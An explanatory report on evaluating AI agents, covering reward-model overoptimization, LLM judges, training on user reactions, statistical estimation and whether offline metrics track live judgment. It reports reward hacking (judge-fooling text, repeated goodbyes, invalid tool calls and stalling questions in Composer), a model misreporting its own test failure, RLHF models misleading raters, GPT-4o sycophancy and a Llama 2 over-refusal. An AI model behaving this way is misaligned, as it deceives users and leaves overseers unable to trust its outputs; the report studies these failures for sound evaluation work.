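where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output has moved from the original model's. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing from 60,000 replies, the most that the researchers tried, would lower it to about 0.66.

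Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't raise the peak.

More recent judges have the same problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated the set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to predict its 0-to-9 scores, then trained language models on those predictions. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most of the language models eventually got a perfect 9 from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed, and using larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

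Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a score seemed to solve the problem, provided they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Language models trained with these judges also got high scores from the gold judge. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that the models were no longer doing what users had asked and had learned to write text that misled both the training judges and the gold judge.

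Accuracy on a fixed set of examples didn't show which judges would be safe to train on. One judge that used written scoring criteria agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a small reasoning judge did (0.90 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But gold scores collapsed during training with the judge that used written criteria. They rose during training with the reasoning judge, although that rise was misleading.

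### Why a second judge may not help

Training with one judge and testing with another is a useful safeguard only if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose an agent has learned to produce failures that the first judge passes. A second judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures will catch 90% of these if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, but none if it makes the same mistakes.

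The experiment by Liu and colleagues is an example of shared errors. They tested one of their misleading models, which has only 8 billion parameters, on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, and it compared pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time. It still chose the small model's creative writing over that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

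Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a panel of nine leading models from seven families whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges under the design-effect formula. Averaging removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

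The judges in a panel should therefore differ in their training data as well as in which company made them. It also helps to have people review a sample of the trained agent's highest-scoring episodes, because any behaviour that the judge overrates is likely to appear in them.

### Predicting reactions from real users

Meta has compared a learned judge's predictions with how its chatbot's users behaved. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Users react this way to only about one message in 1,000.

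The researchers used the judge to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in love reactions when real users tried each version in A/B tests. That is very high for a test that needs no new users. None of these versions had trained directly on the judge's scores.

Next, the researchers did train on them, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts:

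| Weight on predicted love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

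The judge correctly predicted that users would give these versions more hearts. This differs from the failures that Gao and colleagues studied, in which the reward model stopped predicting the ratings it had learned from. Here, the ratings were a poor measure of a good conversation. A more accurate judge would not have fixed this, and might have made the chatbot even more likely to say goodbye.

The increases are also small in absolute terms. A 28% rise takes love reactions from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent.

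### Coding assistants trained on users' responses

Some coding assistants use people's responses directly as the reward. This avoids a learned judge's errors, but the developer still has to decide how much each response is worth. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

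0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show suggestions only when p is above 25%. The real reward also considers the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit to programmers was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

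GitHub Copilot's developers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they now also count how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of their reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, so they added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

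Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that A/B tests showed 2.28% more of the agent's edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They also found two flaws in the reward. At first, the software discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The second flaw is harder to spot in a single conversation, since a clarifying question is often a good idea. The developers noticed it because the overall rate of edits was falling.

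Cursor's training method for suggestions needs fresh responses to the current model, which take 1.5 to 2 hours to collect. Off-policy estimation instead uses an old agent's logs to estimate how people would rate a new one. It weights each logged action by the new agent's probability of taking it divided by the old agent's. In the earlier example, a setter asks for a ball when there are two. The old agent asks which one 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. The setter is satisfied 90% of the time after a question and 50% of the time after a guess, or 58% overall. If the new agent would ask 60% of the time, questions get a weight of 3 and guesses a weight of 0.5, so its estimated satisfaction rate is 0.2 × 3 × 90% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50% = 74%. The method needs a record of the old agent's probabilities, and it can't cover actions that the old agent never took. It also works badly for long episodes,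 because the weights multiply. Thirty actions that are each 1.2 times as likely under the new agent give a weight of about 240, so a few episodes can determine the estimate. Adding a learned judge can reduce this noise, since the weights only have to correct the judge's errors.

### Combining many model ratings with a few human ones

Developers can often afford some human ratings, but not enough for a precise result. A prediction-powered estimate combines them with a much larger number of ratings from a judge model. It takes the model's average rating and adds the average difference (human rating minus model rating) on the episodes that have both.

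Say a judge rates 10,000 episodes and passes 80% of them. People also label 500 episodes that the judge has rated:

| | People say success | People say failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says success | 340 (68%) | 60 (12%) |
| Judge says failure | 20 (4%) | 80 (16%) |

The judge's rating is too high in 12% of these episodes and too low in 4%, so the average difference is −8 points. The estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%.

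The standard error has one part for the difference and another for the judge's average. The difference is −1 in 12% of episodes, +1 in 4% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together they give

√(0.1536/500 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 1.8 points

compared with √(0.72 × 0.28/500) ≈ 2.0 points from the 500 human labels alone. That is a modest gain, equivalent to about 120 extra human labels. Having the judge rate a million episodes would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 differences.

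A worse judge could even do harm. If this one disagreed with people on more than about 20% of episodes, the combined estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by choosing how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled episodes − judge's average on labelled episodes)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.62, which lowers the standard error to about 1.7 points. With the best λ and unlimited judge ratings, the standard error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be with human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore narrow the confidence interval by at most 13%.

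This method remains stable when the judge is poor, unlike the correction that divides by the slope. But it requires separate human labels for each agent, and the labelled episodes must be representative of the rest.

### PULSE and the software agents

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, applied this method to OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and edits software. Their framework, PULSE, prompts users to rate the agent from one to five stars each time it finishes a piece of work. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users, who rated only about 5% of the sessions.

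To fill in the missing ratings, the researchers trained a judge on 15 features of each session, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent had submitted its code to the project. This judge was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its correlation with users' ratings was only 0.29. Three large language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23, and tended to give lower ratings than users did.

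The researchers then ran A/B tests, randomly assigning a version of the agent to each new conversation. Users rated the agent 5.9% higher when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 than on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 7.8% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues report that adding the judge's ratings narrowed the confidence intervals by almost 40% on average, which is surprisingly large. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow them by only about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the judge was trained on some of the same ratings that the researchers used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to treat the smaller differences, such as the benefit of showing a plan, as uncertain.

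The method also can't correct for which users choose to leave a rating. Rated sessions had more user messages than unrated ones, though they were similar in most other ways. If satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, both the judge's training data and the correction will overrepresent them, and the estimated average will be too high. This matters less when comparing two agents, unless one of them changes who leaves a rating. That could have happened here, because users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5.

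The researchers also compared users' ratings with seven benchmarks, each matched to a type of task. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven types of task. The benchmarks and ratings disagreed about which model was better on three types: clarifying and fixing vaguely described problems, doing research, and writing code from scratch. The gap was widest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark but 18% behind in users' ratings.

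The paper reports a negative correlation between the two sets of results, −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. But the seven pairs of differences in that table have a correlation of about +0.3. With only seven pairs, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of these figures is clearly different from zero. The study is fairly good evidence that a model can lead on most benchmarks and still get lower ratings from users, but it provides little evidence of how closely benchmarks and ratings agree in general.

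## Testing whether an offline metric tracks live judgment

The usual way to check an offline metric is to score a set of agents both with the metric and in live sessions, then see whether the two tests rank the agents in the same order. The resulting agent-level correlation reduces each agent to one average score per test, so it doesn't show whether the tests agree about any single interaction.

### Comparing two rankings

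Researchers often measure the agreement with Spearman's coefficient. If n agents have no tied scores, the coefficient is

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between agent i's rank on the metric and its rank in live sessions. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones average 0. Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Live success | Live rank | Metric score | Metric rank | d² |
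|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 1 | 62 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 2 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 55 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 4 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 20% | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five agents can be ordered in only 120 ways, and eight of those orderings give 0.8 or more. A metric that carried no information would still score at least 0.8 one time in 15.

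The coefficient also doesn't reflect how bad each mistake is. Swapping A and B would lower a developer's live success by 5 points, while swapping D and E would lower it by 30, but both count the same.

### The three Playhouse correlations

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports Spearman's coefficient between live scores and each of three offline metrics:

| Metric | Correlation with live scores | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
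|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | 0.46 | 0.045 | 0.01 to 0.76 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| Replay test | 0.81 | below 0.001 | 0.56 to 0.92 |

The correlations and p-values come from the paper, but the intervals are a separate calculation. The first two p-values are consistent with a sample of about 19 agents. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.25 for 19 agents. For the replay test, artanh(0.81) is 1.13, so the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.62 on the transformed scale, which converts back to correlations of 0.56 to 0.92. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because this standard error is meant for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

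The overlap between the three intervals doesn't show that the metrics are equally good. All three correlations use the same live scores, so an agent that scored low by chance in its live sessions affects all of them. A fair comparison has to account for this, and one way is to use a bootstrap, which draws 19 agents at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, then recalculates two of the correlations and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows how much the gap depends on which agents were in the study.

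The bootstrap needs every agent's scores, but a standard paired test needs only the correlations, including the one between the two metrics being compared. According to the paper, replay scores correlate more closely with each automatic metric than live scores do, so the replay scores' correlations must be above 0.46 with action prediction and 0.64 with scripted tasks. If they were 0.5 and 0.7, the p-value for the replay test's advantage would be about 0.04 against action prediction and 0.15 against scripted tasks. So the replay test probably tracks live scores better than action prediction does, but its lead over scripted tasks could easily be chance.

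The paper also points out that developers can filter replay scenarios by their effect on the correlation with live scores. This would inflate the correlation. With 160 scenarios and 19 agents, some scenarios will match the live ranking by chance, and a test built from those would correlate highly with live scores for the same 19 agents but less so for new agents. A developer who filters scenarios this way should report the correlation on agents not used in the filtering.

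### Weak agents make a metric look better

A metric can correlate highly with live judgment just by separating bad agents from good ones. Suppose a metric correctly sorts 19 agents into the worst nine and the best ten, then orders each group at random. Its average Spearman correlation would be 0.75, but it would not help in choosing between two good agents.

The researchers deliberately weakened some of the Playhouse agents, including one without vision and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Many of the better agents had almost the same action-prediction score, so much of that metric's 0.46 correlation may come from the weak ones. The researchers found that the replay test distinguished agents across the whole range. They don't give a separate correlation for the best agents, which a developer choosing between two good agents would want.

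Machine-translation researchers have long used automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one, and have tested whether these metrics track human judgment. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that, in an annual translation competition, the leading metrics had correlations with human judgment as high as 0.9 over a large set of systems. With only the best few systems, the correlations were much lower, and with the best four, some were negative.

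Those were Pearson correlations, which are calculated from the scores. A single system that scores far below the others on both measures can greatly raise a Pearson correlation. Spearman's coefficient, which uses ranks instead, limits the effect of a single outlier but not of a group of weak agents.

The same kind of disagreement can occur with current language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three models translating into two West African languages. For Fongbe, three automatic metrics and human judges ranked the models identically. For Hausa, the metrics put Claude first but the human judges preferred GPT-4o, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between the two rankings. With only three systems, neither result is strong evidence about the metrics. A random order would give a correlation of 0.5 or better half the time, and would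 exactly match the human ranking one time in six.

### Noise makes a metric look worse

Random errors in either score lower the correlation. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation between agents that comes from real differences, and the usual correction is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the live score)

Suppose a metric's true correlation with live quality is 0.95, its reliability is 0.9 and the live score's reliability is 0.8. The observed correlation would then be 0.95 × √0.72, or about 0.81. With these reliabilities, the replay test's 0.81 would be about as high as anyone could hope for. The same noise in the live scores would barely excuse action prediction. Its own score has little noise, because it averages over a great many recorded steps, so its true correlation would be only 0.46 / √0.8, or about 0.51. (The formula is exact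 only for Pearson correlations, but it is a reasonable guide for ranks.)

To estimate reliability, a developer can split the evaluators into two groups at random, calculate each agent's live score in each group, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.67, the reliability of the full score is 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), or about 0.8. Splitting by evaluator matters because verdicts from the same person aren't independent. If the developer tested some agents months after others, this method will overestimate reliability, since any drift over those months affects both groups equally.

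Reliability also depends on which agents are in the comparison. In this invented example, live scores are equally accurate for all agents:

| | All agents | Best agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true live success rates | 15 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of each live score | 2 points | 2 points |
| Reliability of the live score | 225/229 = 0.98 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Expected correlation for a perfect metric | 0.99 | 0.71 |

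Even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with human judgments among the best agents. So the drop in correlation among the best translation systems doesn't prove that the metrics can't compare good systems. Some of the drop may come from noise in the human ratings, and with only four systems, chance can easily produce a negative correlation. Still, a developer can't rely on a metric for close decisions when the only good evidence for it comes from easy ones. More live verdicts on the best agents would help show whether the metric can compare them, while adding more weak agents would only raise the overall correlation.

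The formula covers only random errors. If raters consistently reward the wrong thing, collecting more of their ratings won't help. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) repeated a competition's comparison of translation metrics, replacing the original human ratings with ratings based on errors marked by experts. The ranking changed completely. Almost all the metrics agreed with the experts better than the original human ratings did, so a researcher using the original ratings could have rejected a good metric because those ratings were poor.

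### A good ranking can hide a wrong level

Suppose a metric gives three agents success rates of 40%, 41% and 42%, and live evaluators give them 50%, 70% and 90%. Spearman's coefficient is a perfect 1. But someone who saw only the metric would think the three agents were almost equally good and all failed more than half the time.

Something like this happened in the Hausa and Fongbe study. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a translation's meaning with a reference translation's, scored the Fongbe systems from 0.832 to 0.884. People rated the same systems from 1.03 to 2.20. The best system's human rating was more than double the worst one's, while its BERTScore was about 6% higher.

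The relationship between offline scores and live judgment can also change as scores rise. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* warns that an agent might go from 40% to 60% on the replay test by mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then stall because the remaining ones are much harder. A 5-point gain below 60% could then mean something different from a 5-point gain above it.

A developer who needs live success rates rather than just a ranking can plot live scores against metric scores for some of the agents, fit a line or curve, and use it to predict the live scores of the others. The average prediction error, in percentage points, is easier to interpret than a correlation. An average error of 8 points would be fine for deciding whether an agent is ready for live testing, but too large to detect a 3-point improvement.

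A single curve for converting metric scores to human ratings works only if a given score corresponds to the same average human rating for every agent. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) tested this assumption on translations from a 2023 competition. It compared the curve for all systems combined with the curves for individual systems and found that they differed. A metric can therefore correlate well with human ratings of individual translations and still rank the systems wrongly, because it overrates some systems relative to others.

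In the Playhouse, an agent that asks clarifying questions and an agent that guesses might both get 60% on the replay test, where nobody answers questions. In live sessions, the agent that asks might get 85% and the one that guesses 75%. A curve that converts replay scores to live scores would predict the same live score for both agents, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Agents that learned in different ways

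The Playhouse agents in the correlation study were variants of one imitation-trained agent. They differed, for example, in the amount of training data, network size and how they processed language. More data or a larger network tends to improve most abilities at once, so an agent that gets better at predicting people's actions will probably also get better at lifting, counting and following requests. When agents vary in this way, quite different metrics can all correlate with live success.

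Feedback training can raise one score while lowering another. An agent that stops copying people's pauses becomes worse at predicting them, but setters may like it better. An agent can also learn behaviour that a metric overrates, especially if the metric resembles its reward. A correlation of 0.81 among imitation-trained agents doesn't show how well the replay test tracks live judgment after either change.

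Translation metrics have a similar weakness. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adding human translations to the machine ones made the metrics perform much worse. The metrics had trouble with differences between human and machine translations that don't occur among machine translations.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the underlying problem *objective mismatch*. Nothing guarantees that a language model's reward model, the training that uses it and the tests that follow all favour the same behaviour. They describe the assumption that reward will correlate with later evaluations as "not proven", though developers often treat rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. They also note that reward models often agree with only 60–75% of held-out human preferences.

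One example is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program. It apparently treated the request as being about killing a living creature. A reward model that gives too much credit for cautious wording could encourage such refusals.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it recommends measuring the correlation between reward and evaluation results during training. For a Playhouse agent, that would mean saving copies at several points in feedback training and testing them live. Comparing only the first and last copies might not reveal that live success stopped rising halfway through while the metric kept going up.

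### A benchmark index and graded work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work and has people grade the results. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives October index scores of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both models averaged 65% on the graded tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's small lead on the index did not appear in the human grades.

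A high index score also doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the newer versions named in the title. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

An overall index can hide differences between models because it combines unlike skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of the October pair. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's own tasks include designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. A lead in mathematics may not help much with these, which could be why GPT-6 Astra did no better than Fable 5.1 on them despite its higher index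 score.

Chance could also have hidden a real difference between the two models. In October, each model attempted each of 11 tasks once. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points. Two models with the same average score could therefore differ substantially in ability.

The grades are also easy to misread. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the rubric items, and Hong and colleagues stress that such a task still counts as failed. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone relying on that report could draw the wrong conclusion even if the work met most of the rubric items.

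Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test useful for strong models, but scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable.

The October test graded finished work rather than live interaction. The models worked without human help, so nobody could answer a question or correct a misunderstanding halfway through. The result is a small example of a lead on a benchmark index that didn't appear in graded work, but it doesn't show which model people would rather work with.

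### Predicting the effect of feedback training

A developer who has just trained an agent on feedback wants to know whether it is now better with people, and by how much. A high correlation across many agents doesn't guarantee that a metric can answer this. Suppose agents' true live success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the metric estimates each one with an independent random error of 5 points. The correlation would be about 0.95, but small changes would still be hard to detect:

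| True change in live success | Chance that the metric gets the direction right |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% |
| 3 points | 66% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | over 99% |

The metric could do better than this if it made similar errors on an agent before and after training, since those errors would cancel out. It could do much worse if the training taught the agent to exploit the metric.

A stronger check therefore uses pairs of agents, each consisting of an agent before feedback training and the same agent afterwards. The developer tests both live, at the same time and with the same randomly assigned evaluators, and scores both with the metric. The question is whether the change in the metric predicts the sign and size of the live change. Here is an invented set of results:

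| Feedback training | Change in metric | Change in live success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +12 | +9 |
| Half as much feedback | +8 | +6 |
| Movement only | +6 | +5 |
| Three times as long | +17 | +3 |
| Careless raters | +5 | −4 |

The metric gets the direction right in four of the five cases. Always predicting an improvement would do equally well, so these results give no evidence that the metric can detect harm. The sizes of the gains are more informative. In the first two rows, the live gain is 75% of the metric's gain. Applying this ratio to the longest training run predicts a live gain of about 13 points, but the actual gain is 3. A developer who chose the agent with the largest metric gain would release the one from the longest run instead of the standard one.

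The set of pairs should therefore include failed training runs as well as successful ones. Developers usually have some failed runs already, and they can produce others by training too long or using poor feedback. It also helps to start from several imitation-trained agents. If every pair shares one starting agent, and that agent scored low by chance in its live sessions, every improvement will look too large.

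To test whether the metric predicts the size of a live change, the developer can leave out one pair at a time, fit the relationship between metric changes and live changes on the remaining pairs, and predict the live change for the pair left out. The errors should be smaller than those from predicting the average live change every time. If they aren't, the metric adds nothing to knowing how much feedback training usually helps.

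Guessing would get all five directions right about 3% of the time if improvements and declines were equally likely. Ten pairs would be better because the developer could then accept one mistake, as guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. At the Playhouse's 183 hours per agent, testing ten separate pairs would take about 3,700 hours of live play, which is a lot but less than the roughly 10,000 hours that people spent playing in the tower-building experiment. Pairs with small live changes need more evaluators, or the live test may get the direction wrong too.

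Researchers already run live comparisons that could supply such data. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

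A benchmark's developers could check whether the difference between the two models' scores would have predicted this speed-up. That would be only one data point, though, and the models differ in much more than feedback training. METR also measured people's progress on the task, not their opinion of the model, so a similar study of live judgment would also have to ask them to judge the model.

A metric that passes this check may later stop tracking live judgment. Developers should repeat the check when they change the reward or train much harder against it, because the agent may then learn behaviour that none of the earlier agents had. They should also repeat it when the agent gets new kinds of users or requests, or when they update the metric's scenarios, simulated user or judge model. If new agents score higher than any agent in the original check, the old results don't cover them. *Evaluating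 Multimodal Interactive Agents* says that its team must keep monitoring whether the replay test correlates with live scores.

Between full checks, developers can test a few agents with live evaluators. These should include some agents that scored badly on the metric. If developers test only the high-scoring agents, they won't find out when a good agent has scored badly.

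## When live approval differs from actual benefit

So far, this report has treated live verdicts as the standard that an offline metric should match. But a higher live rating shows only that people approved of the agent more often. The agent may not have done more tasks correctly, and people may not be better off for using it.

Say a woman asks an assistant which of two mortgages is cheaper. Her *verdict* is whether she is satisfied with the answer. *Correctness* is whether the assistant picked the cheaper mortgage, and *benefit* is whether she ends up better off than she would have been without the assistant. These can come apart in several ways:

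| What happens | Verdict | Correct? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant argues well for the dearer mortgage, and she takes it | Good | No | No |
| The answer is right but full of jargon, so she ignores it and takes the dearer one | Poor | Yes | No |
| The answer is right, but a comparison website would have told her just as quickly | Good | Yes | No |

The case in the first row is a particular worry with feedback-trained agents, because their training rewards approval. The last row shows why measuring benefit requires a comparison with people who didn't have the agent.

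### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare language models before and after feedback training. People rated finished answers without talking to the models.

In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. Raters judged both models on 250 questions per task without knowing which one had produced an answer. They earned more for correct verdicts.

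The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one that had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and one that had learned from users' choices between chatbot replies on a public website. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This was a fair imitation of how people judged, because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

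| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the raters' 58.5% error rate was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

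In programming, nearly all of the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. Raters make errors when they approve wrong answers or reject correct ones. If the share of correct answers stays the same, the rise in wrongly approved answers is half the sum of the changes in approval and in errors. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points.

Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds versus 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was more tangled, so raters depended on their tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One faulty program passed four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

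When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers directly, the models answered correctly more often and misled raters much less. The problem seems to come from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in the study's code, which cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training,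 the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full passages.

This is strong evidence that the original reading experiment was a poor model of ordinary feedback training, but weaker evidence that better training wouldn't mislead people. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers could have become more persuasive while becoming rarer. The programming experiment had milder problems. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs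 to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Both teams agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how far the 2024 study shows this happening in normal practice. Its figures are best read as evidence of what can happen when the reward can't detect errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After feedback training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the same benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became more common. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) rose by less. These increases in misleading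 language don't show how many people the model misled.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live tests and offline metrics can both miss such problems. OpenAI used both before updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and neither caught the fault in the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the new version was too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

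The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has since analysed when a bias in preference data passes into the reward and then into a model's behaviour.

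Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' vague unease and released the update.

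In a study of whether offline metrics track live judgment, this update would have counted as a success for the metrics, because they matched users' judgment. That match is reassuring only if at least one of the two tests would have detected the fault. The live test also wasn't fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update was trained on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, that would raise both the reward and the test result.

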